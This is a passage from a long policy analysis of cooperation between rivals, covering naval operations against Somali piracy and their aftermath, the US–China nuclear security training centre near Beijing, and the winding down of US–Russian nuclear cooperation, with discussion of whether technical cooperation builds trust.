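| Period | Attacks | Hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 219 | roughly 50 |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 |
| January to September 2016 | 0 | 0 |

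Naval patrols alone did not cause this decline. Chivers reported that pirates captured no ships in the Gulf of Aden in the last five months of 2009, but total attacks stayed above 200 a year until 2011. The corridor had made the gulf safer, but the pirates had moved into the much larger ocean beyond it.

In 2011 pirates attacked more ships than in 2010 but captured only about half as many. The IMB credited pre-emptive strikes by navies, private armed guards and better protection on the ships. Crews had put barbed wire around their decks and prepared citadels, fortified rooms where they could lock themselves in and wait for help. Chivers said that ships following the industry's recommended precautions were almost never hijacked. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the precautions, because owners who took them may also have had faster ships with higher decks.

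In 2012, by contrast, attacks fell by two-thirds while hijackings only halved, so the share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 12% to 19%. Hijackings therefore fell because pirates made fewer attempts, not because ships became better at repelling them. This fits Lefevre's argument that investors stopped backing pirates because warships were catching more gangs at sea and ships had become harder to board, which together made the business too risky. The figures are not conclusive, because crews may not always have reported skiffs that their guards scared off.

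By 2013 about 35 to 40% of the merchant ships crossing the danger area carried armed guards, who could protect a ship without help from any navy. Crews who hid in a citadel, a fortified room on the ship, still needed a warship or aircraft to come to their aid. It is therefore hard to separate the navies' contribution to the fall in piracy from the shipowners', but both were probably necessary.

Changes on land seem to have mattered less. Atalanta could hand suspects to courts in Kenya and the Seychelles, but navies sometimes had to free pirates because no country would try them. Lefevre thinks poverty and weak government persisted in Somalia, and that by 2016 the criminal networks had found smuggling arms, drugs and migrants more profitable than piracy. If he is right, the campaign suppressed piracy without removing its causes. By his figures, the campaign was still worth the money, because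 the coalition operations cost $1–2 billion a year at their height, much less than piracy was costing shipowners.

### What the navies gained

Before its Gulf of Aden missions, the Chinese navy had never kept ships so far from home for years at a time. By early 2015, more than 16,000 of its sailors and 1,300 marines and special forces had served there, and its ships had escorted about 6,000 merchant vessels, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Global Maritime Presence*. Erickson and Strange (2014) judge that the navy acquired knowledge it "could not have gained otherwise", including how to supply its ships through foreign ports.

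Chinese escort ships called at Djibouti, at the western end of the Gulf of Aden, at least 12 times between January 2010 and June 2013. In 2017 China opened its first overseas military base there. The escorts gave China a practical need for a base and a purpose that other governments found hard to oppose, although piracy did not create its interest in having one.

Chinese writers suspected that the Western navies had motives besides fighting piracy. Li Daguang, a professor at China's National Defense University, pointed out that NATO had gained a military presence in the Indian Ocean that it had lacked even during the Cold War, and he thought the United States was behind it. Russia and India could each keep a warship on a major trade route without joining a Western command. Smaller navies were attracted by the chance to gain command experience, and Singaporean and Turkish officers led multinational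 forces from American warships.

China probably gained the most because it had the most to learn. The United States accepted this at a time when war between the two countries seemed remote, as Powell's account of relative gains predicts. Today, American officers would have more reason to object to an operation in which the Chinese navy learned to fight far from home.

### After NATO's break with Russia

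In April 2014 NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia over the annexation of Crimea. This ended their direct work on piracy, but Russian officers could still meet their NATO counterparts at SHADE, which was not a NATO forum. Combined Maritime Forces' *Information sharing is key at the 39th SHADE Conference in Bahrain* (2016) lists NATO, Russia and China among the participants in November 2016. NATO ended Ocean Shield the following month. Russia, China and India all attended the November 2018 conference, according to Combined Maritime Forces' *CMF and EU NAVFOR welcomes international delegates to 43rd SHADE conference* (2018).

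SHADE may have survived because it required so little of its participants. They had no treaty to renew or joint budget to defend, and a government could send an officer to Bahrain without claiming that relations were good. But piracy had almost disappeared by 2016, so the meetings no longer tested whether Russian and NATO ships would help each other in an emergency.

Lefevre thinks Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a larger practical effect, because NATO went back to defending its own territory. He considers a new NATO operation against pirates highly unlikely.

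### The return of piracy

Somali pirates made their first successful attack in more than five years in 2023, according to American Security Project's *Somali Piracy and Growing Militant Cooperation in the Red Sea*. Foreign navies were concentrating on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, who had begun attacking ships in the Red Sea. In 2024 pirates released the cargo ship *Abdullah* and its 23 crew members for a reported ransom of $5 million.

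The IMB recorded eight incidents off Somalia in 2024, five in 2025 and 13 in the first seven months of 2026, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). These numbers are far below 2011's, but the pirates have captured a large share of their targets. In the first nine months of 2026, they hijacked eight vessels and took 94% of the seafarers held hostage worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026).

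Puntland's maritime police have carried out the most dangerous rescues. On 25 September they freed the tanker *Sibu 1* with its crew unharmed and arrested up to 21 suspects. Four days later they raided the *Honour 25*, which pirates had held since April, and five of its crew died. EU NAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* describes both operations and reports that pirates had abandoned two other ships. *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (Schuler, 2026) reports that pirates still held the tanker *Asana* in late November, more than four months after seizing it.

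The remaining forces still coordinate. When six pirates boarded the *Glamor* on 10 September, the crew shut down the ship's systems and locked themselves in the citadel. Atalanta sent its ships towards the vessel, and a Japanese patrol aircraft working with the Combined Maritime Forces flew low over it until the pirates left, according to EU NAVFOR's *Resolution of a Piracy Incident in the Gulf of Aden* (2026). SHADE held its 53rd meeting in October 2025. But the EU, Japan and the United States are friends, so their work together is little evidence of how rivals cooperate, and it is less clear how much China and Russia still contribute. Lefevre wants India, Oman, Kenya and other countries in the region to take the lead, with outside navies supplying aircraft and intelligence.

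The pirates may also be getting help from the Houthis. The American Security Project cites a 2025 UN report that the Houthis arranged weapons for al-Shabaab, the Somali affiliate of al-Qaeda, in return for more piracy. It also cites reports that the Houthis gave pirates GPS trackers and may have supplied intelligence for a hijacking in May 2026, though the evidence for their help with that hijacking is speculative. If the Houthis are helping the pirates, governments may find it harder to treat piracy as ordinary crime. Iran, which once sent warships against Somali pirates, would then be supporting a group that helps them.

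## 2011 to 2026: the US–China nuclear security centre in Beijing

American and Chinese naval officers could coordinate escorts off Somalia without revealing much to each other. Rivals find it harder to protect nuclear material together, because anyone who helps guard a site may learn what it produces. The United States and China first tried to do so through their weapons laboratories, but an espionage scandal ended that work in 1999. They later cooperated through civilian agencies, and in 2016 they opened a Center of Excellence near Beijing to train people who protect nuclear material.

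### What the weapons scientists showed each other

In the 1990s Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos tried to build a partnership with Chinese weapons scientists like the one he was building with Russian ones. As Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the early contacts came through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to China's weapons programme. Yang first visited Los Alamos in 1978. A few years later he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse.

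In June 1990 five more Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Their hosts knew that only two were weapons scientists, and the other three had links to American intelligence. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that what Americans learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely.

The Chinese showed their visitors more than they got to see in return. In February 1994 Chinese weapons officials toured scientific facilities at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but the US Energy Department refused to let them visit the Nevada Test Site. The Chinese had also asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, electronic codes that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought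 very short-sighted.

Hecker made his own first visit in March 1994. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory that had once worked on the bomb, he found security practices "lax or non-existent". That October he led a team to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons laboratory at Mianyang in Sichuan. The buildings were primitive. The scientists answered questions candidly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but they did not tell him that China was testing a design for a more advanced warhead at Lop Nur that week, and he knew nothing about it at the time.

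The Chinese weapons scientists hoped for joint research in basic physics and computing, which would help them maintain their warheads once nuclear testing ended, but the State Department restricted the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it, and many of them worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. As a result, the American laboratories never had the freedom in China that they had in Russia.

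Workshops began in 1996. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week at the Institute of Atomic Energy showing Chinese officials how to combine physical protection, control and accounting in one system. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) calls this demonstration the first substantive joint project.

### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

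In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and it later extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

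In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors accused him of moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to keep him in solitary confinement before trial. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised when releasing him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious", but says that in nearly 30 years nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

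American fears of espionage were justified. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence and concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W88. The panel thought this had probably sped up China's weapons development, although China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. It also warned against abandoning scientific contacts, which could make weapons safer and help prevent their spread.

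None of this evidence shows that the stolen information came through the joint programme. The informant appeared before the first workshop, so what he revealed cannot have come from the workshops. The timing does not rule out the earlier visits, which began in 1978.

Hecker, who defends the exchanges, argues that the Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons than in how Americans organised research, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along American lines. If he is right, legal contact may have helped the Chinese weapons programme more than the stolen designs did. But American methods were widely described in the open literature, and many Chinese students were learning them at American universities, so refusing the visits would probably not have kept those methods from China. In return, the United States got its best view yet of China's weapons laboratories,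 which it lost when the programme ended.

China broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories after the Cox Report. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Mianyang laboratory, told Hecker that the Chinese general in charge would resume the work if an American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". The general insisted on both, because many Chinese people, including relatives of some of the scientists, had believed the Cox Report and concluded that their country's celebrated bomb designers were copyists.

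American officials would not publicly credit China's weapons scientists as Henderson had credited the Soviets over smallpox, and the Obama administration did not meet the general's conditions. Meanwhile, the Chinese weapons laboratories worked with Russian ones, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than on security.

### Building the centre

The two governments resumed cooperation through civilian agencies in 2004 and held a second demonstration in Beijing the following year. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, but the approach of the 2008 Olympics helped change their minds. American and Chinese teams then improved security for radioactive sources at 11 facilities near the Olympic venues.

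China promised to build a nuclear security centre at the summit Barack Obama held in Washington in April 2010. The two governments signed an agreement to set it up when President Hu Jintao visited the United States in January 2011. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, did not expect construction to start before 2012, and it began only on 29 October 2013. The centre opened on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last of Obama's four nuclear security summits. Zhang (2016), in *China's Nuclear Security*, explains that China wanted to show leadership and be seen as a responsible power. The 2016 summit, also in Washington, gave China a good reason to finish the centre on time.

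China paid 65% of the cost and the United States 35%, according to *Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016). An American official had earlier told The Washington Times (2013) that the United States would spend $10 million. If both figures are right, the centre cost about $29 million, less than a tenth of what the Pentagon spent on the storage building at Mayak in Russia.

The US Energy Department supplied equipment for measuring and accounting for nuclear material, including a mass spectrometer. The Pentagon supplied equipment for testing security devices in different conditions, for a mock emergency operations centre and for training guards. China built the centre, provided the rest of the equipment and runs it through the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, part of its atomic energy authority. The American laboratories Los Alamos, Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest took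 part.

The site is in Fangshan, a district about 35 km from Tiananmen Square. *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016) lists a firing range, a simulated bunker, a mock nuclear processing plant and a dormitory. The site's analytical laboratory has a clean room for detecting traces of nuclear material.

Sandia National Laboratories advised on how to protect the mock plant. Sandia's *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* explains that intruders must need more time to reach the material than guards need to stop them. If guards take ten minutes to arrive after an alarm, for example, the doors and barriers beyond the sensor must delay intruders for longer than that. A stronger fence outside the sensor does not help, because intruders cross it before the alarm goes off.

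The centre has the capacity to train about 2,000 people a year from China and other Asia-Pacific countries, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). This figure does not show how many have attended. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, writes that the centre has taught security staff from across the region to test equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smugglers.

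Some Americans objected to US funding for the centre. John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, told The Washington Times that the Chinese could "afford to cover the entire cost" of improving their own security. He was right that China, unlike Russia in 1992, did not need the money. But for a relatively small sum, American specialists helped write the courses and met the people responsible for China's nuclear material. Other critics feared that China would use the equipment and training at sites that produce material for weapons. It might well do so, but better locks and inventories would make that material harder to steal and would not make Chinese missiles more accurate or destructive.

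### Customs officers and small reactors

A second agreement in January 2011 created a centre where customs officers learn to detect radiation. *US—China nuclear cooperation* (Feder, 2011) places it in Qinhuangdao, about 300 km east of Beijing. By 2016 it had held 45 courses for more than 1,280 officials from China and abroad, according to the *National Progress Report on Nuclear Security of the People's Republic of China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2016). China had also installed more than 1,000 radiation detectors at its ports and border crossings. The customs centre received less publicity than the one in Fangshan, but its training numbers are better documented.

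The two countries also worked together to remove bomb-grade uranium from Africa. China had designed a small research reactor that ran on uranium enriched to about 90%, and had helped build reactors of this type in Ghana, Nigeria and elsewhere. In 2010 the two governments agreed to convert the prototype near Beijing to less enriched fuel, and they finished the conversion in March 2016.

NNSA (2017) announced that American, Chinese and Ghanaian experts, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), converted Ghana's reactor on 13 July 2017. The old fuel was on a plane to China by the end of August, according to World Nuclear News' *High-enriched uranium returned from Ghana* (2017). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the project cost more than $20 million and that the IAEA chose China to carry it out because the reactor was Chinese.

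Nigeria's reactor was more urgent because the terrorist group Boko Haram was active in the country. *Chinese Leadership in Nuclear Security* (2019) describes fears that the group might obtain the reactor's highly enriched uranium. In late 2018, technicians replaced that fuel with Chinese-made fuel enriched to 13%. NNSA (2018) announced in December that more than a kilogram of the old fuel had gone back to China, leaving no known highly enriched uranium in Nigeria.

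Davenport points out in *Nigeria Ships HEU to China* that a kilogram is far less than a warhead needs. The uranium that Americans flew out of Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire weighed more than 500 times as much. Per kilogram, the African conversions were an expensive way to reduce the danger, but they removed it permanently, and thieves might otherwise have combined small amounts from several places. According to *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel*, reactors of this type were still running on bomb-grade fuel in China, Pakistan, Iran and Syria after the Nigerian project.

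The conversions were easier to arrange than work inside China. China knew the reactors and could make the new fuel, while the United States had decades of experience converting other reactors. Neither country had to open a secret site to its rival. The host governments also wanted the work done, as Kazakhstan had in 1994.

### The military stocks

The centre has no formal role at the sites that hold most of China's bomb material, a gap that Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist, criticised in 2016. The laboratories and facilities that control most of that material, and all of China's nuclear weapons, had not formally taken part in cooperation since the Cox Report. In an article for The Huffington Post, Zhang wrote that the military sector "arguably matters most" and blamed its exclusion on politics.

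The White House had answered critics of the centre by promising that it would not be used to secure Chinese weapons. Zhang thought the United States should help secure them. Americans who mainly fear a Chinese attack have little reason to help the Chinese military, but those who mainly fear nuclear terrorism do, because a terrorist who stole plutonium from a Chinese military store would be just as dangerous as one who stole it from a civilian plant. Xi Jinping made a similar point about weakest links at the 2014 summit, when he said that the amount of water a bucket holds is "determined by its shortest plank".

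Some of what the civilian agencies learned has probably reached the military sites. China's atomic energy authority is responsible for nuclear material in both sectors, and some people from defence institutions reportedly joined workshops. Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding U.S.-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* considers it reasonable to assume that the lessons will spread, but warns that the benefits will be limited unless Americans know what problems the military has. Hecker is less consistent, writing that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites but also admitting that nobody on the American side is sure how much the defence complex adopted.

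### Did the centre make China's material safer?

Zhang's 2016 report describes the problems the centre had to address when it opened. China had no national standard for the kind of attack a nuclear site must be able to defeat, and it did not require sites to test their guards with realistic mock attacks. At some uranium enrichment plants, guards had switched off the detectors at the exits to keep them from wearing out. Many Chinese experts doubted that terrorists were a credible threat, and senior managers pointed to 50 years without an accident.

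These were mostly problems of rules and habits, which more American equipment could not have fixed, because a detector is useless if a guard turns it off. Training was therefore a sensible remedy, at least for the guards and managers who attended. But the centre could not write China's regulations or make plant managers spend money on enforcing them.

The published evidence covers what the two countries built and taught, but much less of it shows whether Chinese plants became better protected against theft. The best evidence of improvement comes from Hecker, who has visited China some 40 times since 1994 and writes that the lax practices he first saw have changed dramatically. He knows the subject as well as any outsider, but he is judging work that he promoted. The change began long before the centre opened, and he gives the IAEA part of the credit. The centre may have helped to sustain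 the improvement, but it cannot account for most of it.

### The end of official cooperation

The centre opened when relations were already worsening. Obama and Xi had agreed in September 2015 to hold annual official talks on nuclear security, and the first round took place in February 2016. But later that year American prosecutors charged the state-owned China General Nuclear with illegally acquiring American nuclear know-how. The Justice Department also said Chinese hackers had broken into Westinghouse, an American reactor builder, while the company was negotiating to sell its technology to China legally.

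In 2018 the Trump administration severely restricted civil nuclear exports to China. Pan explains that officials feared theft and military use of the technology, for example in submarine reactors. The restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor in China. They targeted valuable technology rather than security measures such as guards and fences, and the removal of Nigeria's uranium still went ahead that year. But each government was becoming less willing to be seen helping the other.

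American law also makes it harder to spend threat reduction money in China. The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to commit Nunn–Lugar funds for China in half-yearly instalments and report to Congress, which gives opponents there regular chances to object. The rule for Russia is stricter, since Congress must specifically authorise any new spending there. Because the law restricts spending in China but does not ban it, it cannot explain why official cooperation stopped.

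Unofficial work filled part of the gap. From 2014, Stanford University brought American specialists together with Chinese ones, including some from the weapons laboratories that the official programme had left out. They worked through hypothetical attacks with radioactive material and discussed how to trace its origin. The organisers avoided most disputes over secrets by focusing on how terrorists might behave rather than on security technology. The COVID-19 pandemic halted the Stanford programme in 2020.

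China has since enlarged its nuclear arsenal, which Hecker puts at perhaps 600 warheads. The Chinese military therefore has more to protect, but Americans are less willing to help. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. Hecker thinks it sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report". Thorpe writes that the two governments would now find it extremely difficult to build another such centre together.

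### Back at the centre in July 2026

On 28 and 29 July 2026, American and Chinese experts met at the centre for a Track II dialogue on nuclear security. NTI organised it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, which runs the site. The two sides had met several times in this dialogue since 2018. NTI says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on the subject, but the Chinese government still let a state body host the meeting.

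The participants discussed how AI could help protect nuclear material, for instance by detecting intruders, simulating more realistic attacks and tracking material in transit. They also discussed the risks that attackers would use AI to break into a plant's computers and that staff would rely on it too much. They agreed that people must stay involved in every decision about AI at nuclear sites, and that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern its use in nuclear security.

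The two delegations also discussed small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build cheaply in factories. The participants thought these reactors would need extra protection, which could cancel out much of the saving. Both delegations insisted that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities. They hoped to influence the 2027 review of the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the only binding international agreement on the subject.

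These subjects all concern civilian facilities or rules for every country, so the experts could discuss them without asking how either side guards its weapons. Hecker had gone to Mianyang in 1994 to pursue that question.

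## 2012 to 2022: the end of US–Russian cooperation and the question of trust

Hecker and his colleagues achieved far more in Russia than in China, but that work ended too, as the American and Russian governments closed down nearly all their nuclear cooperation between 2012 and 2022. By then their specialists had worked together for two decades, so the way the cooperation ended is a good test of whether technical projects make rival governments trust each other.

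### The umbrella agreement expires

The umbrella agreement for American projects in Russia, which the two governments had extended in 1999 and 2006, was due to expire in June 2013. In October 2012 Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the Americans knew Russia did not want another extension (Collina, *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*).

Russia's most specific complaint was about liability for accidents that American contractors caused. This dispute had nearly ended the agreement in 2006, yet the draft that American officials offered in 2012 was, according to Lugar, virtually identical to the old text. Russia also complained about unequal access. Arms Control Today's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* explains that Russians could not visit American sites on the same terms because Russia was not paying for any work there. These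 complaints added to older ones about secrecy and dependence on aid.

American officials wanted to continue because Russia had more missiles to scrap. Outside experts also worried that Russia would give the work low priority if it had to pay. Lugar thought the Russians wanted to amend the programme rather than end it, and he was partly right.

On 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower replacement under a 2003 agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia. Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that Russia took over the cost of destroying its missiles and chemical weapons, and that its Defence Ministry dropped out. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, kept working with the Americans to protect nuclear material. If Russia blamed Americans for an accident, the two sides would have 90 days to settle the matter before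 Russia could go to court.

A State Department official called the new arrangement "more of an equal partnership". Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, thought Russia had decided that the money was not worth letting foreigners into its most sensitive military sites. Both descriptions are plausible. Russia could now afford its own fences, so American help saved it relatively little, but American visitors could still learn as much about the sites as before.

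### After Crimea

The narrower partnership was still growing when Russia seized Crimea in March 2014. Three months earlier, Rosatom and the US Energy Department had agreed to expand joint research by their laboratories.

The United States was the first to cut cooperation. In April the Energy Department put some joint research and meetings on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*. The Pulitzer Center reports that these included visits between Russian and American laboratories to discuss reactor safety. The United States also suspended a joint commission whose nuclear working group had been led by the head of Rosatom and the American deputy energy secretary.

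At a meeting in Moscow in December 2014, Russian officials said they would accept no more American help securing Rosatom's nuclear material. Eight sites still needed improvements, according to Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015), and the Energy Department said Russia would pay for the remaining work itself. That month Congress withheld the $92.3 million the department had requested for security work in Russia. It later banned such spending unless the administration issued a national security waiver.

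Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist who had advised the White House on nuclear material, told PRI (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer say that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". Rosatom blamed American sanctions. In the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*, Bunn noted that Rosatom still wanted to cooperate on nuclear energy and science, and he argued that neither side should have cut anything off. The Americans had cut the science and the Russians then cut the security work, so each government had in effect stopped the part that the other valued more.

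Some projects continued. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* lists the return of Russian-supplied uranium from other countries and security improvements at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Cooperation continued almost without interruption after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, even though the two governments suspended many other security programmes. It did not survive the crisis over Ukraine in 2014. Personal ties between specialists cannot explain the difference, because they were at least as old in 2014 as in 2008. The sanctions over Ukraine and Russia's reduced need for American money are better explanations.

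### The plutonium agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia had each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, enough in total for about 17,000 weapons. Under a 2010 amendment, Russia would use its share in fast-neutron reactors, and the United States would turn its own into fuel for ordinary power stations. The expected lifetime cost of the American fuel project then rose to $50–60 billion. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed diluting and burying the American plutonium instead.

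Russian officials objected that the diluted plutonium would still be weapons-grade and that the United States could dig it up. The Energy Department replied that recovering it would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. The agreement let either side change its method if the other consented, but *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016) reports that formal talks had not begun because Russia was waiting to see what Congress decided.

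Putin suspended the agreement on 3 October 2016, hours before the United States broke off talks with Russia on the war in Syria. His decree, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) published in translation as *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016), cited "unfriendly actions" and American failure to dispose of the plutonium as agreed. Engineers might have settled the dispute about dilution, but a Russian law then set political conditions for resuming the agreement. The United States would have to lift its sanctions over Ukraine, compensate Russia for them and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO after 2000.

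That week Russia also suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and ended joint work on converting reactors to safer fuel. "We can no longer trust Washington in such sensitive areas", the Foreign Ministry said. Little work stopped as a result. The research was already frozen, and IPFM's *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016) reports that the Russian government considered the reactor work largely complete. The more serious loss was the planned international inspection of how both countries disposed of their plutonium.

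Putin's decree also ruled out using the plutonium for weapons. Russia formally left the agreement in October 2025, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) finds that this promise apparently still applies. It also notes that the agreement was never in force because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law.

### The invasion of Ukraine

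Cooperation on other countries' nuclear programmes lasted longer. After Russia annexed Crimea, its diplomats helped negotiate the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia later helped Iran export its excess uranium. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia kept this work separate from its disputes with the United States. Russia had been receiving aid at home, but in the Iran talks it helped set the terms. This suggests that Russian leaders objected more to depending on Americans than to working with them.

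That separation ended in 2022. In March, when negotiators were close to reviving the Iran deal, Russia demanded a written guarantee that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran. It then ran short of munitions in Ukraine and turned to Iran for drones. In August, it blocked the final document of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia may still have preferred an Iran without nuclear weapons, but Iranian weapons were now more important to it than agreement with the United States.

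Trade proved more durable. Dalton and colleagues found in 2024 that Western governments had largely avoided sanctioning Rosatom because their power stations depended on Russian fuel. Rosatom's officials also remained businesslike in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporting countries agree on rules for nuclear trade.

### The case for spillover

Spillover is the hoped-for spread of trust from a technical project to the wider relationship. The idea owes much to David Mitrany, a political theorist who argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that governments should start with practical tasks on which they already agree, such as running railways or controlling disease. Each task would have its own international body. Mitrany expected that people would have less reason to fight as they came to depend on these bodies.

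The political scientist Peter Haas proposed a different mechanism. Governments facing an unfamiliar problem often ask experts what is causing it and what to do. If experts in several countries already agree, their governments may adopt similar policies even if relations between them don't improve. Haas called such groups of experts epistemic communities. In his best-known case, scientists and officials around the Mediterranean persuaded governments, some of them hostile to each other, to support a joint plan against pollution.

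The usual slogan among nuclear scientists is "doomed to cooperate". Bidgood and Potter (2021), in *End of an Era*, trace it to Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister of atomic energy whom Hecker liked to quote. They also argue that cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons leads to further cooperation on that problem, partly because negotiators who meet regularly come to trust one another. This claim is more modest than Mitrany's because it does not extend to better relations on other subjects.

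The best nuclear example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet weapons scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the results allowed the two countries to ratify a treaty in 1990 that limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The scientists also got to know each other, which helped when the weapons laboratories began working together after the Soviet collapse.

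But the two governments, not the scientists, had started this process. They had signed the treaty in 1974 and arranged the experiment because they wanted a way to verify it. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential* recounts that Washington and Moscow also had to approve the first exchange of laboratory directors, in February 1992. Political leaders therefore both opened and closed the laboratories, which is the main argument against spillover.

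Scientific exchanges with China followed a similar course, helping diplomacy only after political leaders had chosen to pursue it. Hecker cites the historian Pete Millwood, who calls the exchanges a catalyst for US–Chinese diplomatic relations. American scientists made little progress with their Chinese counterparts from 1966 until President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. About five delegations a year then travelled in each direction, and Jimmy Carter's administration used these contacts to help prepare for full diplomatic relations in January 1979. The number of exchanges tripled that year.

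### Earthquakes and diplomacy

It is hard to tell from such cases whether projects improve relations, because governments tend to approve projects when relations are already improving. Disasters such as earthquakes are a better test because governments don't choose when they happen.

Ilan Kelman, who studies disasters, has collected cases of enemies helping each other after earthquakes, floods and storms, and summarises the results on his website, Disaster Diplomacy. Working together on a disaster can speed up diplomacy for weeks or months, but only if something else, such as trade or secret talks, has already given the two sides a reason to negotiate. Over several years, changes of leadership and old grievances matter more than disaster work, which sometimes makes a conflict worse.

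Kelman and a colleague, writing in The Korea Times (2012), observe that earthquakes in Iran could have improved its relations with the United States but never did. In Aceh, Indonesia, rebels and the government were already exploring talks when the tsunami of December 2004 struck, and they made peace the following August. Sri Lanka had a stalled peace process when the same tsunami hit, but its civil war resumed afterwards. An existing peace process therefore seems necessary, but not sufficient, for a disaster to help bring peace.

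Disaster relief usually ends within months, whereas American and Russian specialists worked together for more than 20 years. But Kelman also studied long-term work, such as planning for future earthquakes, and reached the same conclusion. His findings fit the nuclear record well. The laboratories moved quickly in the 1990s because both governments wanted them to, but their work could not reverse the later decline in relations.

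### Sharing nuclear locks

Trust between experts might still matter in a smaller way, by determining what they can accomplish while their governments allow them to work. Permissive action links, the coded locks that China once asked Agnew for, are an example. Early American versions were little more than combination locks. Engineers built later ones deep into the warhead, so that a thief could not easily bypass them, and designed them to disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

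A nuclear power has reason to want such locks on its rival's weapons, because it could be the target if a rogue officer or terrorist fired one. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares four cases to explain why the United States nevertheless withheld this technology from some countries while sharing it with others.

| Recipient | Technology | Earlier contact between weapons experts | American decision |
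|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple locks | Very little | Shared |
| China | Complex locks | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | Complex locks | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Extensive | Shared |

Ding's explanation is that simple and complex devices require different kinds of sharing. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans were putting combination locks on their weapons, they could design their own. American officials could therefore share the idea in public while revealing almost nothing about their warheads, as John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, did in a 1962 speech.

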